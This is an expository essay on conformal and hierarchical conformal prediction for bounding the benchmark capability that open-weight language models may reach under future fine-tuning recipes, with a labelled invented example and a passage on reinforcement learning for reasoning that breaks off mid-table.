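# Coverage guarantees for post-fine-tuning capability when new recipes differ from past ones

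## The upper bound a developer wants, and how conformal prediction builds it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters (its weights) anyone can download. Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They pretrain a base model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it for a particular use with a shorter course of further training. If a developer publishes the base model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it with a recipe of their own choosing. A recipe here means the complete fine-tuning procedure, including the method, data, compute and any stronger model used as a teacher. Many people fine-tune published models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading platform for sharing them, and the family tree of one IBM base model there has 146 derivatives.

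Nobody can recall weights once they are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add that the developer can no longer see what people do with them. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that an assessment before release has to address a distribution of possible variants and the upper envelope of what the weights allow.

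One way to look for that envelope is for the developer to fine-tune the model before anyone else can. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe doing this at OpenAI before the company released its gpt-oss models, and they criticize earlier assessments for testing only the release version. This shows how capable the developer's own recipes can make the model today, but how capable someone else's recipe will make it next year has to be predicted, with a stated error rate.

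To make this precise, fix a benchmark with scores from 0 to 100, and let Y be the score of the new base model after a future recipe. Before release, the developer wants a number U such that

P(Y ≤ U) ≥ 1 − α.

The miss rate α is the tolerated probability that the score ends up above the bound, and 1 − α is the coverage, so a miss rate of 0.1 means 90% coverage. The trivial bound, U = 100, always satisfies the condition but gives no information about the score. A useful method must produce a tighter bound.

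The condition limits Y only from above, because underestimating the capability of fine-tuned versions is much more serious than overestimating it. A developer that underestimates it has irrevocably released something more capable than it said, whereas one that overestimates it has made a safer release than it claimed. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021) makes the general point that exceeding an upper bound often has different consequences from falling below a lower one, which is a reason to set the two separately. A two-sided interval would also use part of the allowed error rate on low scores, which the developer doesn't need to guard against. An equal-tailed 90% interval allows 5% of scores above it and 5% below, so its upper end is a 95% upper bound, which is higher than the 90% upper bound the developer could have quoted.

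### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that turns past prediction errors into bounds on new cases. Vovk, Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s, and the simpler "split" version dates from 2002. The idea is much older for one-sided bounds. *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (2025) notes that one-sided conformal bounds can reproduce the classical prediction limits read off a sorted sample, which date back to work by Wilks in 1941.

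The procedure below is the one-sided form of the procedure in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026). A "case" is one base model with one recipe applied to it.

1. Fit a predictor on one set of past cases. It takes measurements made before fine-tuning, such as the base model's own benchmark results, and returns a predicted score.
2. Take n other past cases, the calibration set. For each, compute the residual: observed score minus predicted score. A positive residual means that the recipe took the model further than predicted.
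3. Sort the n residuals from smallest to largest and pick the k-th, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Add that residual to the predicted score of the new base model. The sum is U (or 100, if the sum comes out above 100).

The residuals in step 2 keep their signs. Textbooks mostly use absolute residuals, which give an interval around the prediction. *JANET* (2024), a conformal method for time series, also replaces absolute residuals with signed ones to get one-sided regions instead of intervals. If the predictor has overestimated nearly every past case, the k-th signed residual is negative and the bound falls below the prediction, as it should.

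Steps 1 and 2 use separate cases because a predictor usually fits the cases it was trained on better than new ones. Residuals from the training cases would therefore be too small, and the bound too low. A variant called full conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the predictor for every candidate value of the new score. It uses the data more efficiently but requires far more computation.

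### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented and stay the same from here on. A developer has records of 10 past recipes, each applied to 20 base models, which gives 200 cases with one residual each. It fitted its predictor on other cases. The predicted score for the base model it is about to release is 40. When the residuals are sorted from smallest to largest, the 181st is 9 points, the 191st is 12, the 198th is 17, and the last is 21.

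For 90% coverage, k = ⌈201 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈180.9⌉ = 181. The 181st residual is 9 points, so pooling all 200 cases gives the bound U = 40 + 9 = 49.

Higher coverage uses a residual further up the sorted list, but the rank k cannot exceed n, so (n + 1)α must be at least 1. The developer therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%. With fewer, there is no residual to add, and Angelopoulos and colleagues set the threshold to infinity, which gives only the trivial bound of 100 on a scale that ends at 100.

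| Coverage | Fewest cases for a finite threshold | Residual used when n = 200 | Bound in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 181st (9 points) | 49 |
| 95% | 19 | 191st (12 points) | 52 |
| 98.5% | 66 | 198th (17 points) | 57 |
| 99% | 99 | 199th (between 17 and 21 points) | between 57 and 61 |
| 99.5% | 199 | 200th (21 points) | 61 |
| 99.9% | 999 | none | 100 (trivial) |

The lower rows may be unreliable because each depends on one or two extreme past cases. A developer who asks for 99.5% gets a bound equal to the new prediction plus the worst error on record.

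### Why the bound holds

The proof is short, and it is worth following because everything that can go wrong with new recipes goes wrong at one identifiable step.

Write R₁, …, Rₙ for the calibration residuals and Rₙ₊₁ for the residual of the new case, which nobody knows yet. The new score stays at or below U exactly when Rₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest of the n calibration residuals. (If U has been cut off at 100, the score cannot exceed it anyway.)

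Adding the new residual, Rₙ₊₁, to the list gives n + 1 values. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that Rₙ₊₁ is at or below the k-th smallest of the old n values if and only if it is at or below the k-th smallest of all n + 1. The second condition implies the first because adding a value to a list can never raise its k-th smallest entry. The first implies the second because, if the new residual is above the k-th smallest of the full list, removing it leaves the k-th smallest unchanged, so the new residual is also above the k-th smallest of the old values. The argument so far uses no probability and holds for any list of numbers.

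The next claim is that the new residual is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. If so, the chance that it lands in one of the lowest k places is k/(n + 1). Since k was (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this chance is at least 1 − α, which completes the proof. In the example, it is 181/201, or 90.05%.

The claim about equally likely places is the assumption of exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. For the developer, this means that if a colleague shuffled the 201 cases and removed the labels, the data would give no clue about which case was new. Cases drawn independently from one distribution (the "i.i.d." condition) are exchangeable. So are cases drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. Exchangeability therefore does not require independence,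 but it does require every case, including the future one, to have the same distribution. Strictly, the proof requires the residuals to be exchangeable, which follows from exchangeable cases if the predictor comes from separate data and stays fixed.

The formula for k uses n + 1 because the new case also takes a place in the list. Taking the 180th of 200 residuals, the plain 90th percentile, would give coverage of only 180/201, or 89.6%. With the correction, at most 9.55% of past residuals may lie above the threshold, slightly less than the 10% that the developer will tolerate in future. If the threshold is the 181st residual, 19 of 200 (9.5%) lie above it.

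The proof allows for ties, which occur in real benchmarks because two models can get the same number of questions right. Ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which here is between 90% and 90.5%, so the method is only slightly conservative.

The same ranking also shows how unusual a new result is. Suppose somebody fine-tunes the released model and it scores 58. Its residual is 18, and at most two of the 200 past residuals are that high or higher. Under exchangeability, the probability of a residual ranking that high is at most 3/201, or about 1.5%. Such a result gives the developer some reason to doubt that the new recipe belongs with the old ones.

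### Coverage on average, and coverage with the calibration set in hand

The 90% in the proof is an average over both the new case and the calibration set. If many developers each collected 200 cases, computed a bound and then tested one new model, about nine in ten would see a score at or below their bound. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. But each developer has only one calibration set, and would rather know the probability that a new score is at or below the bound computed from those particular 200 residuals. This probability is called calibration-conditional coverage, and it varies from one calibration set to the next.

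If the cases are i.i.d. and there are no ties, the coverage that a calibration set delivers follows an exact Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. This is because the fraction of the population's residuals at or below each calibration residual is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of these n fractions. In the example, the distribution is Beta(181, 20), with a mean of 90.05% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Nine calibration sets in ten would give true coverage between about 86% and 93%. A calibration set has a 47% chance of giving less than 90% coverage and a 1.5% chance of giving less than 85%.

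I.i.d. sampling with 200 cases is thus fairly reassuring. But with only 9 cases, the minimum for a 90% bound, true coverage follows a Beta(9, 1) distribution and has a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of being below 80%. The marginal guarantee is 90% for both sample sizes, so it is a poor guide to how many cases to collect. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does the reverse calculation, finding the number of calibration cases needed for a chosen confidence. A developer who wants to be 95% sure that a nominal 90% bound has at least 88% true coverage needs roughly 650 cases.

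A developer can also get that confidence by choosing a larger residual from the sorted list. To be 95% sure that true coverage is at least 90%, it should use the 188th residual instead of the 181st. The 191st, which gives the bound of 52, is safer, with a 0.35% chance that true coverage is below 90%. The developer can describe 52 as a bound with 95% coverage on average over calibration sets, or as a bound with at least 90% coverage, with more than 99% confidence that this holds for the calibration set it has. I.i.d. sampling supports both descriptions, and the developer should state in the release document which one it means.

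General inequalities also bound the shortfall, but more loosely than the exact Beta calculation. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) attributes to Vovk a bound of exp(−2nγ²) on the chance that coverage falls more than γ below target. For 200 cases and a 5% risk, this allows a shortfall of 8.7 points. Duchi's own inequality accounts for α and allows 7.6, while the exact calculation gives about 4. His improvement matters more for stricter bounds. At 99% coverage, his inequality allows 4.6 points, while Vovk's still allows 8.7.

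Checking a bound against later results adds further noise, because the check uses a finite number of cases. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the observed coverage follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. For a 90% bound with 200 calibration cases and 20 independent new ones, the standard deviation of the observed coverage is about 7 percentage points, so finding 17 of the 20 new scores below the bound would be no evidence against it.

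All of these figures require i.i.d. cases; exchangeability is not enough. As an extreme example, suppose 201 fixed, distinct residuals are shuffled and one is held back as the "new" case. The sequence is exchangeable, so the marginal guarantee holds. But because the pool is fixed, the other 200 residuals determine the missing one, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0 or 1. The developer's 200 cases are not i.i.d. either, because models fine-tuned with the same recipe tend to deviate from predictions in similar ways. The Beta figures above are therefore a best case.

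### What "distribution-free" covers

Writers on conformal prediction call it distribution-free, which is accurate within limits. The developer doesn't have to assume that residuals follow a bell curve, or that their spread is the same for small and large models. The guarantee holds no matter how the predictor is wrong. It also holds for the number of cases the developer has, whether 200 or 20, whereas many statistical results hold only as the sample grows without limit. These properties are a large part of the method's appeal to a developer with a short and messy record of past fine-tuning.

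A bad predictor does raise the bound, though. Suppose the predictor returned zero for every model. Each residual would then equal a past score, and the bound would be the 181st smallest past score, the same for the weakest and strongest base models. That bound would be valid on average but nearly useless. If prediction errors are larger for some kinds of model, the developer can divide each residual by an estimate of its typical size, fitted on the same separate data as the predictor, and then multiply the resulting margin by the estimate for the new model. The coverage guarantee still holds, and the margin now varies with how large the prediction error is likely to be.

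Choosing a predictor by its performance on the calibration set can break the guarantee even when the cases are perfectly exchangeable. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, an analyst compares two predictors' errors on the calibration set and keeps the better one. Coverage is then no longer guaranteed to reach 1 − α, because the analyst chose the predictor that happened to do well on the calibration cases, without using the new case. A developer who tries a dozen predictors should compare them on data separate from the calibration set.

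Coverage of 90% overall does not guarantee 90% for every kind of base model, either. The misses might fall mostly on the largest models, which are likely to be the ones that matter, and almost never on small ones. Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee coverage at every value of the predictor's inputs. Duchi restates Vovk's result that, if the inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee for all distributions must return infinitely large regions with probability at least 1 − α, for almost every input. Guarantees for a few broad groups of models are feasible, given enough cases in each group.

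The bound also applies to a single future case, while a base model may have a hundred derivatives. If ten future cases were exchangeable with the 200 past ones, the probability that all ten stayed within their bounds would be only 36%. Ten fine-tunes of the same base model would probably have correlated results, so the true figure would differ, but the best of them is still more likely to exceed 49 than a given one is. A developer who cares about the best of many attempts, as the term "upper envelope" implies, needs a calibration set in which each residual comes from the best result of a comparable number of attempts on a past model. Building such a set uses up data quickly.

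The method still requires exchangeability. "Distribution-free" means that the distribution can have any shape, but the past cases and the future one must still share it. For fine-tuning this is a strong assumption, since people invent recipes to beat the earlier ones, and a new class of recipe can lift scores by more than the developer would expect from the old residuals. The calculation would still return 49. The developer couldn't detect the problem from the calibration set, because all 200 of its residuals come from the ten existing recipes.

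## Why the number of recipes, not of models, limits the guarantee

The bound of 49 relies on the 200 past cases and the future one being exchangeable. Even if we generously assume that future recipes are exchangeable with past ones, the bound can fall well short of 90% coverage.

Models fine-tuned with the same recipe tend to have similar prediction errors, so the 200 residuals fall into ten groups. If the new model is fine-tuned with an eleventh recipe, its residual belongs to none of these groups, so someone given all 201 cases in shuffled order could often pick it out.

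*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) distinguishes predicting another measurement on a known subject, such as a patient, from predicting a measurement on a new one. For a known patient with several past measurements, a statistician can apply ordinary conformal prediction to that patient's data alone. A measurement on a new patient is harder to predict, because it is not exchangeable with the pooled data once any patient has contributed more than one measurement. Recipes correspond to patients in this comparison. If the developer expects users to apply its fourth recipe to the new model, the 20 past cases of that recipe are a proper calibration set, and the 90% bound adds the 19th smallest of their residuals to the prediction. No such set exists for a recipe that nobody has used yet.

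### What pooling can cost

The rank proof carries over if we treat the eleventh recipe as a full group of 20 fine-tuned models, one of which is the new model, even though the developer has seen none of their results. There are then 220 residuals. Any of the 11 recipes could equally well have been the new one, and any of its 20 models could equally well have been the new model, so the new model's residual is equally likely to take any of the 220 places. It is at or below the k-th smallest of the 220 with probability k/220, or slightly more if there are ties. The developer's threshold is the k-th smallest of the 200 residuals it can see, which is at least as high as the k-th smallest of all 220, so coverage is at least k/220. For the 181st residual, that is 82.3%.

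Pooling can do exactly this badly. Suppose there are eleven recipes. One is very strong and lifts 19 of its 20 models far above prediction but leaves the last one low. Another is fairly strong and lifts all 20 by somewhat less. The other nine are ordinary. The recipe still to come is one of these eleven, chosen at random.

- If an ordinary recipe is still to come, all 20 of its residuals stay below the threshold.
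- If the very strong recipe is still to come, the 20 highest past residuals all belong to the fairly strong one. The 181st is the lowest of these, and 19 of the 20 new residuals exceed it.
- If the fairly strong recipe is still to come, only 19 past residuals are high. The 181st is an ordinary one, and all 20 new residuals exceed it.

Altogether 39 of the 220 possible new cases exceed the bound, or 17.7%, where the developer had announced 10%.

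### Hierarchical conformal prediction

To restore 90% coverage, the developer needs k/220 to be at least 0.9, so the rank k must be at least 198. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives the general method, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), which also works when recipes have different numbers of models. HCP requires hierarchical exchangeability, which means that reordering whole groups, or the cases within any one group, doesn't change the joint distribution. With K past recipes, the method runs as follows.

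1. Give each past recipe a mass of 1/(K + 1).
2. Share that mass equally among the recipe's residuals, so that a recipe with N models gives each of them 1/((K + 1)N).
3. Put the remaining 1/(K + 1) at infinity. It holds the place of the new recipe, whose residuals nobody knows.
4. Go up the sorted residuals, adding their masses, until the total reaches 1 − α. The residual at that point is the threshold.

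In the example, each of the ten recipes gets a mass of 1/11 and each residual gets 1/220. The total reaches 0.9 at the 198th residual, which is 17 points, so the 90% bound rises from 49 to 57. At 95%, the method returns the trivial bound of 100 because the mass at infinity is 1/11, or 9.1%, which is more than the 5% the developer would tolerate.

| Residual used | Bound | Guaranteed coverage if all cases are exchangeable | Guaranteed coverage if recipes, and models within them, are exchangeable |
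|---|---|---|---|
| 181st | 49 | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| 191st | 52 | 95.0% | 86.8% |
| 198th | 57 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| 200th | 61 | 99.5% | 90.9% |

Testing more models doesn't help with this. If the developer ran each of its ten recipes on 200 base models instead of 20, it would have 2,000 residuals, the mass at infinity would still be 1/11, and the 95% bound would still be trivial. A finite threshold now requires as many recipes as ordinary conformal prediction requires cases: 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. A developer that can afford 200 fine-tuning runs should therefore spread them over as many recipes as it can find:

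| Recipes | Models per recipe | Residual used for 90% | Residual used for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 198th of 200 | none (trivial bound) |
| 20 | 10 | 189th | 200th |
| 40 | 5 | 185th | 195th |
| 200 | 1 | 181st | 191st |

With one model per recipe, HCP is the same as ordinary split conformal prediction.

Giving each recipe equal mass matters when some recipes have many more cases than others. Suppose one popular recipe accounted for 110 of the 200 cases and nine others for 10 each. If the cases were pooled, the popular recipe would supply more than half of the evidence about what an unknown recipe might do. HCP gives each of the ten recipes a mass of one eleventh.

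HCP also requires the predictor to be fitted and calibrated on different recipes. Lee and his co-authors split the data by group, so that no group is used for both. The developer in the example fitted its predictor on other cases, and for the 57 to hold, those cases must also come from recipes outside the ten used for calibration. Otherwise the predictor already reflects how far these ten recipes lift a model, and its errors on them will be smaller than on an eleventh. The developer therefore needs ten recipes for calibration and some more for fitting.

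### The price of few recipes

With few recipes, HCP can be much more cautious than its stated coverage suggests. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* that the method in effect uses the quantile of the available residuals at level (1 − α)(K + 1)/K, where K is the number of recipes. For ten recipes and a 90% target, this is the 99th percentile. Lee and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1). At the same target, this bound is 108% for ten recipes, so it doesn't limit coverage, and it drops below 100% only from 20 recipes on. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* also extends HCP to use a new recipe's first results, once some exist.

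How cautious the bound of 57 is depends on how tightly the residuals clump by recipe. If the choice of recipe made no difference to the residuals, the bound's coverage would be 98.5%, and the 8 points the developer added would be unnecessary. If the recipe almost entirely determined the residuals, the 200 residuals would amount to little more than ten separate values, and average coverage would be close to 10/11. Coverage would also vary widely between developers. If recipes were drawn independently from one population, the coverage from a given set of ten would follow a Beta(10, 1) distribution, with a 35% chance of being below 90% and an 11% chance of being below 80%. The developer can estimate the clumping from its own records, but that estimate also rests on ten recipes.

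Dunn and her co-authors offer three alternatives, but none of them makes up for having only ten recipes. In *subsampling once*, the developer draws one model at random from each recipe and applies ordinary conformal prediction to the ten residuals. The guarantee is exact, but the 90% bound is then based on the largest of the ten, it changes with the draw, and 190 results go unused. *Repeated subsampling* averages over many such draws, which makes the result more stable but weakens the guarantee to 1 − 2α, although they report that coverage in practice is close to 1 − α. *CDF pooling* averages the distributions of the groups and takes the quantile of the average. They recommend it to anyone who is content with coverage that becomes correct as the number of groups grows, but this gives little assurance with ten recipes. In the example, it would pick the 180th residual and give a bound no higher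 than the original 49.

### One new case, or most cases under a new recipe

Coverage of 90% for one case from a new recipe is an average over recipes, so it can arise in very different ways. The bound might hold for nine models in ten under every new recipe, or it might hold for every model under nine new recipes in ten and for none under the tenth. The difference may not matter to a developer releasing a single base model, but it should matter to one releasing a family of models in many sizes, and to a regulator relying on the same bound for many developers' models, because in the second case a single new recipe can make the bound fail for all of those models at once.

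*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines a coverage goal for each concern. Its "environments" correspond to recipes here. *Hierarchical coverage* means that a single new case from a new environment stays within its bound with probability at least 1 − α, which HCP guarantees. *Level (α, δ) coverage* means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − α of the cases observed in the new environment stay within their bounds. Here α limits the share of models that exceed their bounds under an acceptable recipe, and δ limits the probability that a new recipe is unacceptable.

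Their split method for the (α, δ) aim takes a quantile of quantiles. In the one-sided form, with both rates at 0.1, the developer takes the 19th smallest of the 20 residuals within each recipe, since 21 × 0.9 rounds up to 19. Across the ten recipes, 11 × 0.9 rounds up to 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten resulting numbers. If a new recipe is then tried on 20 models, there is at least a 10 in 11 chance that 19 or more of them fall within the bound.

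That threshold depends on how the high residuals clump by recipe. It is the 190th residual in the pooled list if the ten highest come from ten different recipes, and the 199th if the 20 highest all come from one recipe. HCP uses the 198th in both cases because its threshold depends only on the pooled list and the masses.

With 20 models per recipe, the error rate α can be as low as 1/21, and more models would allow a lower value. But the other error rate, δ, cannot go below 1/11 until the developer has more recipes. Extra models therefore allow a stronger guarantee about the share of models that a typical new recipe leaves within bounds, but they don't make the new recipe more likely to be typical.

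Duchi and his co-authors also propose a method that doesn't require setting recipes aside for the predictor. For each environment, it refits the predictor on all the others and computes residuals on the one left out. To get an upper bound, the developer would add the quantile of quantiles to the highest of the refitted predictions for the new model. In their tests on neurochemical measurements and species classification, this method tended to give smaller prediction sets than the split method when there were few environments, and larger ones when there were many. A developer with a dozen recipes in all would probably do better with the refitting method.

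### The best of several future recipes

Users of open weights try many recipes, compare the results and keep the best. The developer therefore needs a bound that holds for all the recipes that will exist during the period it cares about, not only for one future recipe drawn at random, which is the case considered so far.

Give each recipe a single number, the largest residual among its 20 models, and suppose that n past recipes and m future ones are exchangeable. The largest of all n + m numbers is equally likely to belong to any recipe. If it belongs to a past one, every future recipe stays below the past record, and if it belongs to a future one, the record falls. So

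P(all m future recipes stay below the best of n past ones) = n/(n + m).

With ten past recipes, the guarantee is 91% for one future recipe, 67% for five and 50% for ten. The largest residual in the example is 21 points, so these guarantees apply to a bound of 61, the highest the residuals can supply. The IBM base model mentioned earlier has 146 derivatives. If the makers of only ten of them had used their own recipes, the guarantee for a bound set this way would have been at most 50%.

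| Future recipes (m) | Guarantee for the bound of 61 | Coverage if recipe made no difference and all cases were exchangeable | Past recipes needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99.5% | 9 |
| 5 | 67% | 98% | 45 |
| 10 | 50% | 95% | 90 |
| 100 | 9% | 67% | 900 |

The true value lies between the two middle columns, and is closer to the lower figure when the clumps are tighter. Nobody knows m in advance, and it keeps growing because published weights stay available. As m grows, the guarantee tends to zero for any fixed number of past recipes. A developer can therefore give such a guarantee only for a stated number of recipes, or for a period in which it expects no more than that number.

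This ratio has long been used in environmental monitoring. EnvStats' *Nonparametric Prediction Interval for a Continuous Distribution*, a statistical software manual page, applies it to groundwater. Engineers have 18 measurements of a solvent from clean wells, the highest being 12 parts per billion, and take four more at a well that may be contaminated. One of the four is 14 parts per billion. If the well were clean, the chance that all four would stay below the old maximum is 18/22, or 82%, so a clean well has nearly a one in five chance of causing a false alarm. But the 18 measurements come from only three wells, six from each. If wells differ as recipes do, exchangeability between wells guarantees only 3/4, and the chance of a false alarm could be as high as one in four.

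A developer might accept that one future recipe in five beats the bound, or might want to use a threshold below the record. The general formula, which the manual page credits to Danziger and Davis (1964), covers both. The probability that at least j of m future values fall at or below the r-th smallest of n past values is

Σ C(i + r − 1, i) · C(m − i + n − r, m − i) / C(n + m, m), summed over i from j to m,

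where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts the ways in which the m future values can be interleaved with the n past ones, all equally likely. For each i, the numerator counts those with exactly i future values below the chosen past value. These mix with the r − 1 past values that are also below it, while the other m − i mix with the n − r past values above it. With r = n and j = m the formula reduces to n/(n + m).

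With ten past recipes and five future ones, there is a 67% chance that all five future recipes stay below the highest past result, and a 90.5% chance that at least four do. If the threshold is instead the second-highest past result, the chance that all five stay below it falls to 43%.

*Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2024) uses the same rank distribution to bound any chosen quantile of a batch of future results, including the maximum. It proves that its bound is the tightest valid one among rules that always pick the same rank from the calibration set. For the maximum, the gain over simpler methods is small. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of future recipes and bounds each one separately. To cover five future recipes at 90%, it needs 49 past recipes, while the exact calculation needs 45. A developer with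 only ten past recipes therefore can't get this guarantee by using better statistics.

The same reasoning gives an easy way to check the assumption that recipes are exchangeable. If they are, the n-th recipe to appear beats all earlier ones with probability 1/n. Ten recipes listed by date should then include about three record-setters (recipes that beat all earlier ones, counting the first), and the chance of six or more is only 2%. A developer who finds six has good reason to doubt that the eleventh recipe will behave like a random draw from the first ten.

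The developer can avoid guessing m by using the calibration set mentioned earlier, in which each residual comes from the best of many attempts on a past model. If the developer recorded the best result within a year of release for each of its 20 base models, the 19th smallest residual would give a 90% bound. But the developer must then assume that the new model's first year of recipes is exchangeable with those of the old models. Models released in the same period will have been fine-tuned with many of the same recipes, so the 20 residuals are clustered too.

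### When the same base models recur under every recipe

HCP assumes that each recipe has its own separate group of models. In real records, the same popular base models appear under many recipes, so the data form a table with recipes as rows, base models as columns and a residual in each cell. Some base models respond unusually well to any fine-tuning, so residuals in the same column tend to be similar, as do residuals in the same row. This breaks hierarchical exchangeability, because reordering the models within one recipe alone would separate each model's residual there from its residuals under other recipes.

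A weaker symmetry may still hold, in which reordering whole rows or whole columns leaves the distribution of the table unchanged. Lunde, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* that the rank argument needs only this kind of symmetry, provided the permitted reorderings can move any cell to any other cell's position. If the new recipe is applied to one of the 20 old base models, the table grows to 11 rows and 20 columns. Under this symmetry, each rank is equally likely to fall in any of the 220 cells, so the 198th residual gives 90% coverage as before.

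But the developer's model is also new, which adds a column. The full table now has 11 × 21 = 231 cells, of which the developer has seen 200, and it cares about the cell where the new row meets the new column. By the earlier count, the guarantee is only k/231, which is 85.7% for the 198th residual and 86.6% for the largest, so a 90% guarantee seems impossible.

That count is too pessimistic, because it ignores where the unseen cells lie. To exceed every recorded residual, the corner has to exceed everything outside its own row and column. Two cells in different rows and different columns cannot both do this, since each would have to exceed the other. All the cells that can do it therefore lie in a single row or column, so there are at most 21 of them among the 231, or 1 in 11, and the bound of 61 keeps its 90.9% guarantee. A cell that exceeds the 198th residual may have up to two larger cells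 outside its row and column. A similar but longer count finds at most 23 such cells, or 9.96%, so the bound of 57 just keeps its 90%. Whichever is fewer, recipes or base models, limits the guarantee, so twenty recipes tried on ten base models would give the same 1 in 11.

All this assumes a full table, but real tables have gaps because people run a recipe on the models they expect it to suit. Lunde and his co-authors deal with gaps in a related kind of table, where rows and columns list the same objects, such as proteins that may interact or countries that trade. They assume that relabeling the objects doesn't change the joint distribution of the data and the gaps. Their guarantee then holds for any finite sample, but only if the target cell was selected in the same way as the calibration cells. For fine-tuning, this means that if the recorded pairs of recipe and model are promising ones,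 the future pair must be promising by the same criteria. In 500 simulated tables of 200 objects, intervals with a 90% target covered between 88% and 91% of the test cells, depending on how the data were split and which model made the predictions.

For a missing cell, Lunde and colleagues weight each recorded residual by the estimated odds that its cell would have been empty. Coverage approaches the target only as the table grows, and only if hidden traits of the row and column determine the chance of a gap and the analyst can estimate that chance well. This method could fill in the result for an old recipe that nobody tried on an old model. But a new recipe on a new model has an empty row and an empty column, so the analyst has no data for estimating the chance that its cell would be filled.

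Lunde and his co-authors review other results on such tables, which rest on different assumptions. Gui and colleagues treat the table as fixed and assume that its cells are revealed independently at random. They weight the target by the worst case over all cells, which tends to make the result conservative. Liang and colleagues guarantee coverage for groups of cells at once, but need to know the exact probability that each cell is missing. Shao and Zhang allow any pattern of gaps, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as nobody uses the data to pick the target cell. That condition is hard to meet for open-weight models, because users read the published results and then choose the recipe that did best on similar models.

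Recipes can also clump, because those that share a method resemble one another, much as models under one recipe do. Suppose the developer's ten recipes belong to three classes and the next recipe belongs to a fourth. The mass at infinity is then 1/4, so no finite bound can have guaranteed coverage above 75%, however many recipes each class contains. Even 75% requires the new class to be exchangeable with the three old ones.

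## How reasoning training and distillation differ from earlier recipes

Reinforcement learning for reasoning and distillation, two classes of recipe that spread in 2025, give reasons to doubt that a new class is exchangeable with the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, trains a model to reproduce worked examples. Reinforcement learning for reasoning needs no such examples, and distillation takes them from a stronger model. Both change what determines the score, so residuals from supervised recipes are a poor guide to either.

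### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

This method needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with unit tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a typical version. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, reasoning included. Fixed rules reward a correct final answer and the required format, but nobody grades the reasoning. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then gives each answer an advantage:

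A = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from that question in that round.

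The peer-reviewed version of the work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that first-try accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A predictor that allowed for half of this rise would have been 31 points too low, compared with a largest residual of 21 points in the invented example.

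The effect also depends on the base model in ways that older recipes may not reveal. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, while models with 32, 230 and 671 billion improved a lot. Size was not the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally fine-tuned version. A developer who calibrated on the early small-model runs would have recorded almost no gain from a method that later added 62 points to a large model's score.

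### More frequent solutions or new ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new solutions or only makes it produce existing ones more often. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. To estimate it, they sample n answers per problem (n ≥ k), count the c correct ones, and average

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

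Pass@k is the share of all possible sets of k sampled answers that contain at least one correct answer. A problem with one correct answer among 256 samples scores 0.4% on pass@1, 25% on pass@64 and 100% on pass@256.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. In one controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba base model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

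| Training steps | Correct on the first try (pass@1) | Correct at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

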